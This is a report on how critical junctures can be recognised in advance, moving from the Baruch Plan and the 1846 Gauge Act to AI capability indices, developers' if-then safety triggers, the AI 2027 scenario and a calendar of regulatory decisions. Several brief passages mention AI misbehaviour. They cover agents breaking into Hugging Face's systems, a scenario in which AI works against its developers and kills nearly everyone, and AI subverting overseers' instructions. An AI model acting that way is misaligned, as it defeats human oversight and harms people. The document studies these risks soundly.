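The people who tried to bring atomic energy under international control knew that the moment mattered. When Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls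 were working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy the bombs before agreeing on controls. Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year. Ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission supported his plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

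Some contemporaries also judged accurately how much time they had. In June 1945, Manhattan Project scientists warned in the Franck Report that other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. General Groves, who ran the project, had thought the Soviets might need up to twenty years, partly because he believed they lacked uranium.

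Baruch's audience knew who had to decide and what was at stake, but not whether the outcome was still open. American negotiators could not see how Stalin weighed the offer. He had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had already supplied him with American designs. If the chance of agreement peaked at 40%, the failure of the talks raised the chance of an uncontrolled arms race by 40 percentage points. If it peaked at 2%, the talks hardly mattered. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, doubts that a different American approach would have changed Stalin's mind.

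They also had reason to think that failure would be more final than it was. The failure of 1946 may have settled whether the superpowers would have an arms race, but how far nuclear weapons would spread was still undecided. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Governments agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and nine countries have them today.

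### The Gauge Act, 1846

An earlier decision that drew less attention created the problem the Gauge Act was meant to solve. In 1835, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel persuaded Parliament to leave the width of the track out of the Act authorising the Great Western Railway. He then set the rails about seven feet apart, while most other lines used 4 feet 8½ inches. This caused little trouble until 1844, when the two systems met at Gloucester and porters had to move goods by hand from one train to another.

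By 1845, a royal commission could study the problem of having two railway gauges, which people could only imagine ten years earlier. Brunel's broad-gauge engines were faster in trials, but the commissioners recommended the narrower gauge, which had 1,901 miles of track in Britain compared with 274 miles of broad gauge. Delay would have been expensive, since in 1846 alone Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new railway, more than four times what existed. That August, it made the narrower gauge the rule for new passenger lines in Great Britain.

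Collingridge's dilemma was mild here because people saw the harm before most of the track had been laid. Careful observers could tell that most of it was still to come by comparing the miles already built with the miles proposed in bills before Parliament.

They predicted the Act's effects less well. It allowed exceptions, companies kept building some broad-gauge lines, and the Great Western did not convert its last broad-gauge track until May 1892. The Act's probability jump was probably modest, because 87% of the mileage already used the winning gauge. Its leverage was very high, at about 165, because the inquiry and legislation took 13 months and the standard has lasted 180 years.

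Australia shows what might have happened without a common rule on railway gauge. New South Wales and Victoria chose different gauges in the 1850s, and passengers between Sydney and Melbourne had to change trains at the border until 1962. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend such comparisons because one country may have followed a path that another could have taken but didn't.

### Can statistics give a warning?

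Researchers who study lakes, climates and other complex systems have proposed a warning sign that doesn't require knowing what anyone intends. As some systems approach an abrupt change, they recover more slowly from small disturbances. The disturbances then pile up, so measurements vary more. A simple model has

xₜ₊₁ = φxₜ + new shock,

where x is the distance from normal and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. The variance of x is the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − φ²).

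| Share of a disturbance left after one period (φ) | Periods until half has gone | Variance, compared with that of the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 times |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 times |

The method has worked in an experiment on a lake in Michigan. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish, and in 2011 they reported that warning signs had appeared more than a year before the lake's food web finished changing. But a large enough shock can push a system into a new state without any slowing beforehand. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that if researchers examine only systems that collapsed, they will find apparent warnings even where the collapse was due to chance. Political scientists who study only revolutions make the same mistake.

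Institutions seldom produce enough data to detect a rise in φ. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 with reasonable confidence takes about 125 measurements from before the rise and another 125 from after it. Collecting that many would take about 21 years with monthly figures and 250 years with yearly ones. Over such periods, governments change what they measure and how.

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) present a model in which people's skills collapse once AI passes a threshold of ability. They fitted it to average mathematics scores from PISA, an international school test, with internet use as a proxy for reliance on machines. The seven rounds from 2003 to 2022 were too few to estimate reliably how fast people learn in the model, but results from 15 countries (102 data points) were enough. However, the average score had fallen by only about 6%, so the data can't show whether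 a collapse lies beyond the threshold.

Financial markets do produce enough data, and Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues found in 2016 that share prices became more variable before major crashes but did not recover more slowly. Rising variance may therefore be a useful sign of strain in markets, and perhaps also when it appears in daily polling or records of system failures. It is a poor guide to political junctures, where a small group may make the decision in a month. At best, such signals indicate that Soifer's permissive conditions are present.

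### Features that people can check in advance

Four features can be recognised without hindsight: an open choice, a named decision-maker, a deadline, and a mechanism that would make the result last. The table applies them to the four histories.

| Episode | Open choice? | Decider | Deadline | What would make the result last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German chancellorship, January 1933 | Yes | President Hindenburg | Parliament due to meet on 31 January | Control of police and emergency powers |
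| Article 177, 1957 | Yes, though few noticed | Six governments | Signing of the treaty | Courts and litigants who gained by using it |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Unclear | American and Soviet leaders | Year-end vote | Rival bomb programmes |
| Gauge Act, 1846 | Yes | Parliament | New lines awaiting approval | Cost of moving track |

The checks would have raised an alarm about Hindenburg's choice and the railway bills. For the Baruch Plan, they would have pointed to the main unknown, whether Stalin would accept any inspection at all. To test whether a choice is open, an observer can ask whether someone with the power to adopt an alternative has seriously considered it. Public speeches are weak evidence of this, while draft texts and concessions are better.

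The importance of Article 177 would have been the hardest to recognise in advance, but not impossible. National judges gained influence by sending cases to the European court, the court gained authority by answering them, and litigants gained a new way to challenge their governments. Someone reading the draft could have asked who would benefit each time a court used the clause. Few people had a reason to ask that about a minor procedure, so the checks work only if someone applies them to dull provisions too.

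"The arrival of advanced AI" fails the checks as it stands, because no single person or body decides it and it has no deadline. The dispute over the research exemption in the EU's AI Act meets them much better. The question is still open, and the European Commission and then the courts will decide it, perhaps starting within weeks. Companies would organise their research around an early answer.

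## Which warning signs and triggers are used for AI?

Unlike a European investigation, an intelligence explosion has no decision-maker or approximate date. People who want advance warning of one watch indicators, which are measurements whose changes suggest that a critical juncture is near. Some also agree on triggers, which are indicator levels at which they have promised to act.

| Tool | What it helps people foresee | What it leaves out |
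|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Roughly how able the best models will be in a year | Which dangerous skill comes next |
| AI's share of AI research | Whether AI is starting to speed up its own development | How far the speed-up will go |
| Trigger | What a company or regulator has promised to do | Dangers without a threshold |
| Scenario | The order in which choices might come up | Reliable dates |
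| Calendar | When scheduled decisions fall due | Emergencies |
| Incident | Repeats of a failure that has already happened | Failures of a new kind |

### Capability indices

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counted 37 tests. The method gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, chosen so that the model's expected score on the test is close to

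1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should get about half the marks. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, as Globaia explains, so a score is informative only when compared with another model's.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step before answering. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. Extending the trend to November gives about 168, so the new score came about five months ahead of the trend.

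That looks like an acceleration, but the index is imprecise. Epoch's error range for Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, which is about half a year's progress on the trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that Epoch also changed its statistical method on 4 November, five days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so the June and November scores may not be strictly comparable. A change of pace usually becomes clear only after several more models come out.

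An index also can't predict particular skills. Kolt and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2% of them, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected them to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 then solved more than 25%. Because the average could rise smoothly while one skill improves suddenly, someone watching for the first model that can design a pathogen needs a test of that ability.

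### AI's share of AI research

Company records could give earlier warning of an intelligence explosion than test scores, and code is the easiest part of them to count. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that AI was making 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind by September 2026. But only 11.9% of proposed changes went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction, and people still had to steer, correct or rewrite the rest. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress.

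Amdahl's law, an old rule from computer engineering, explains how AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. If AI does a share p of the work and makes that share s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose that coding takes up 30% of a research project. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the project would go only about 1.4 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

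Google DeepMind's public message changed within weeks. On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads its work on the Gemini models, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He used the term loosely to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Two days earlier, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) had reported him saying that full self-improvement was still far away, although agents already controlled part of the lab's computing budget. The lab hasn't disclosed how large a part. His 29 November statement and the October report could both be right if AI's help is mostly making up for research that keeps getting harder.

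By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Yet agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concedes that some of these figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. For example, researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power.

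In the most thorough outside check so far, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't judge which figure is best because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

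In August, public data alone gave little reason to suspect a doubling inside one company three months later. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that people were discovering security flaws and mathematical results faster than before, but that records for training small standard models efficiently were falling no faster than usual. The paper calls this "somewhat of a puzzle", since researchers had reported striking successes with AI on similar problems.

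Some indicators stop working as AI spreads. METR had been measuring how much faster programmers finish tasks with AI, which requires them to do some tasks without it. By February 2026, so many programmers refused to do tasks without AI that METR (2026) considered its estimates of the speedup unreliable and probably too low.

GovAI's *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a wider set of measures, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert their overseers' instructions. Outsiders could also watch the market price of computing power, which Todd would expect to rise if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. Companies can't redact this price, but it can also rise for other reasons. Genewein and colleagues call tracking such indicators a relatively modest measure that could bring disproportionate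 benefits.

### Triggers agreed in advance

In 2024 Karnofsky described what he called if-then commitments. A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will delay releasing or even developing the model until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer must be able to block such requests and stop thieves from stealing the model's weights. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the promise, and the developer has time to build the safeguards.

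Most large developers now have something similar. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its staff work out the main ways a model could cause such harm, then set each level at the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to cause it. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company itself makes the final decision on whether to accept the remaining risk.

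| Trigger | Who checks it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "Critical" hacking ability | OpenAI | Crossed by GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic: "dramatic acceleration" of AI research | Anthropic, with a review by METR | Disputed |
| Anthropic: no further training without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 |
| EU: 10^25 training operations | European Commission | Crossed by the leading models |
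| California: 10^26 training operations | State authorities | Almost certainly crossed by the leading models |

OpenAI acted on its trigger before anyone was sure that its model Astra had crossed it. On 7 August 2026, the company moved work on Astra into more secure research systems because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers used other models instead, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction made work on one model safer without slowing OpenAI's research as a whole, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that such triggers will slow an intelligence explosion.

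Anthropic's trigger for automated research is harder to apply. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

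In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in November that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed. In an earlier review (2026), METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same risk, partly because a staff survey it cited was too small and too coarse.

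When estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, nobody can establish whether the true figure is above 2. Companies could avoid this dispute by deciding beforehand who has to prove what. For instance, the safeguards could apply as soon as an outside reviewer finds it plausible that a model has crossed the threshold. METR's review would have triggered the safeguards under that rule.

Companies can also change their promises. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list later that year. Anthropic had promised not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready, but in February 2026 it replaced that promise with a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the change. A company that stops alone may only let less careful rivals take the lead, so an if-then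 commitment is least reliable when keeping it would require the greatest sacrifice.

Laws mostly use computing power as the trigger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can therefore punish a company for ignoring the triggers in its framework, though the company still writes those triggers.

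A computing-power threshold is easy to apply because a developer can work out before training whether its model will cross it. But the computing power needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. Two years after one model reaches the European threshold, another developer could match it with about a ninth of the computing power and stay below the threshold, unless the Commission designated the model separately. Kolt and colleagues note that AI laws often include ways to update their rules but don't specify what information should prompt an update.

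On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a time-based trigger. According to Huxiu, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next generation. Inspectors could check a date more easily than a speed-up, although someone would have to define "breakthrough". METR's work at Anthropic took 77 days, so the delay would allow about one serious outside review if reviewers could start immediately.

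### Scenarios with branch points

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems increasingly take over its research, until its best model becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027. That autumn, evidence emerges that a newer system is working against its developers. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending, the committee carries on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and people keep control of AI, but a handful of them hold enormous power.

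The branch point is specific enough to prepare for because a named committee has to make a choice that is still open, in very little time. A government could ask today who would sit on such a committee and whether its members could get independent technical advice within a few days. The answers would be useful whether the decision came in 2027 or 2035.

Its dates are less dependable. In early 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025. The quantities they could measure had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, though most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive in March 2028, about 35 months after publication instead of 23.

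By November 2026, some readers thought the *AI 2027* scenario was too slow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) took METR's finding at Anthropic to mean that events were several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is rough, because the scenario's speed-ups apply only to progress in algorithms, while METR measured how fast models were improving from all causes. Still, assessments of the scenario's timing shifted a lot in under a year, which is a reason to use it to rehearse decisions but not to plan around its dates.

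### A calendar of decisions

The simplest tool, which requires no theory of AI progress, is a list of dates when decisions are due or new rules take effect.

| Date | Event | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | Trump and Xi |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | Possible EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | European Commission |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | State officials |
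| 3 January 2027 | New Congress begins its term | House and Senate |
| 12 January 2027 | Texas legislature meets | State legislators |
| 2 August 2027 | EU rules reach models that were on sale before August 2025 | Developers and the Commission |
| 2027 | UN principles on space resources | UN space committee |

Dates like these matter in Texas, for example, because the legislature meets for 140 days every other year. Its 2027 regular session ends on 31 May, and the next begins in January 2029. Anyone whose proposal for Texan data centres isn't ready by spring 2027 will probably have to wait about 20 months, unless the governor calls a special session. AI as good as top experts could arrive between the two sessions, according to Kokotajlo's forecast.

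Most entries on a calendar will turn out to be routine. To find the ones that matter, someone still has to check whether each choice is open and what would make its result last.

### Will any event convince everyone?

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that no event before advanced AI arrives will create common agreement that it is time to act. He began with a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When they were in groups of three, someone reported it in only 38% of groups, compared with the 98% expected if each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone. Each student saw the others sitting calmly and took this as a sign that nothing was wrong.

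Yudkowsky argues that most people already know smoke can mean fire, and that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected AI to produce many warning signs but nothing that would serve as an alarm, since experts could always point to something machines still couldn't do. Even the people closest to a technology may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later.

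The incidents of 2026 are a fair test of the argument. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after its agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July. European officials demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. About 1,337 employees of leading AI companies, including chief scientists and chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called their statement a plea that followed the year's warning shots.

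These responses count against a strong reading of Yudkowsky's argument, in which people would see signs of danger and not act. A public statement also works partly as an alarm, because each signatory learns that many colleagues are worried too. But the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, and didn't agree that it was time to do so. Trump was still resisting curbs in September, and Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn. Yudkowsky's narrower claim, that no event would produce common agreement to stop or slow down, has been right so far.

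Agreed triggers are an attempt to provide a warning that would otherwise be missing. The dispute over Anthropic's 1.97 figure suggests that people can still disagree about whether a trigger has been met, especially when the company being warned holds most of the evidence.

### Acting on a sign that is usually wrong

Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year of a critical juncture in the rules for AI research. A warning sign appears in 80% of the years with a juncture and in 10% of those without one. In 200 such years there would be 10 junctures, and the sign would appear in 8 of those years. It would also appear in 19 of the 190 ordinary years. The chance of a juncture, given the sign, is therefore

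8 / (8 + 19) ≈ 30%.

In an example with invented numbers, a sign that sounds reliable would be a false alarm seven times in ten, because junctures are rare. If the sign appeared in 30% of ordinary years, seeing it would raise the chance of a juncture to only 12%. Nobody has seen enough junctures of this kind to estimate the real numbers.

Even so, a 30% chance can justify substantial precautions. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of a juncture times the loss it would prevent. That justifies spending up to 5% of the possible loss without any information about the sign, and up to 30% once the sign has appeared. Keeping a few experienced testers on call is probably cheap enough to do every year. An outside review of a company's research, or a delay of two or three months before it uses a new model, may be worth it only after the sign has appeared. A permanent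 ban on automated research would usually need much stronger evidence. But for someone who counts human extinction among the possible losses, even a 5% chance could justify very expensive precautions, so the sign would make little difference to which ones are worth taking.

Frequent false alarms are a reason to let measures triggered by warning signs expire unless new evidence supports them. Companies that have repeatedly delayed a model because of false alarms may refuse to do so again.

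A second sign, just as reliable and independent of the first, would raise the chance from 30% to 77%. But independent signs are hard to find. Epoch's index and METR's published case both rely heavily on benchmark scores, so a flaw in the benchmarks could distort both. A rise in the index together with a change in how researchers spend their days would be better evidence than a rise in two indices.

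If no sign appears, the chance of a juncture falls to about 1%. But two of the ten junctures in the example come without warning, so legislators and regulators would still need a draft rule and someone who understands it, even in years with no sign.
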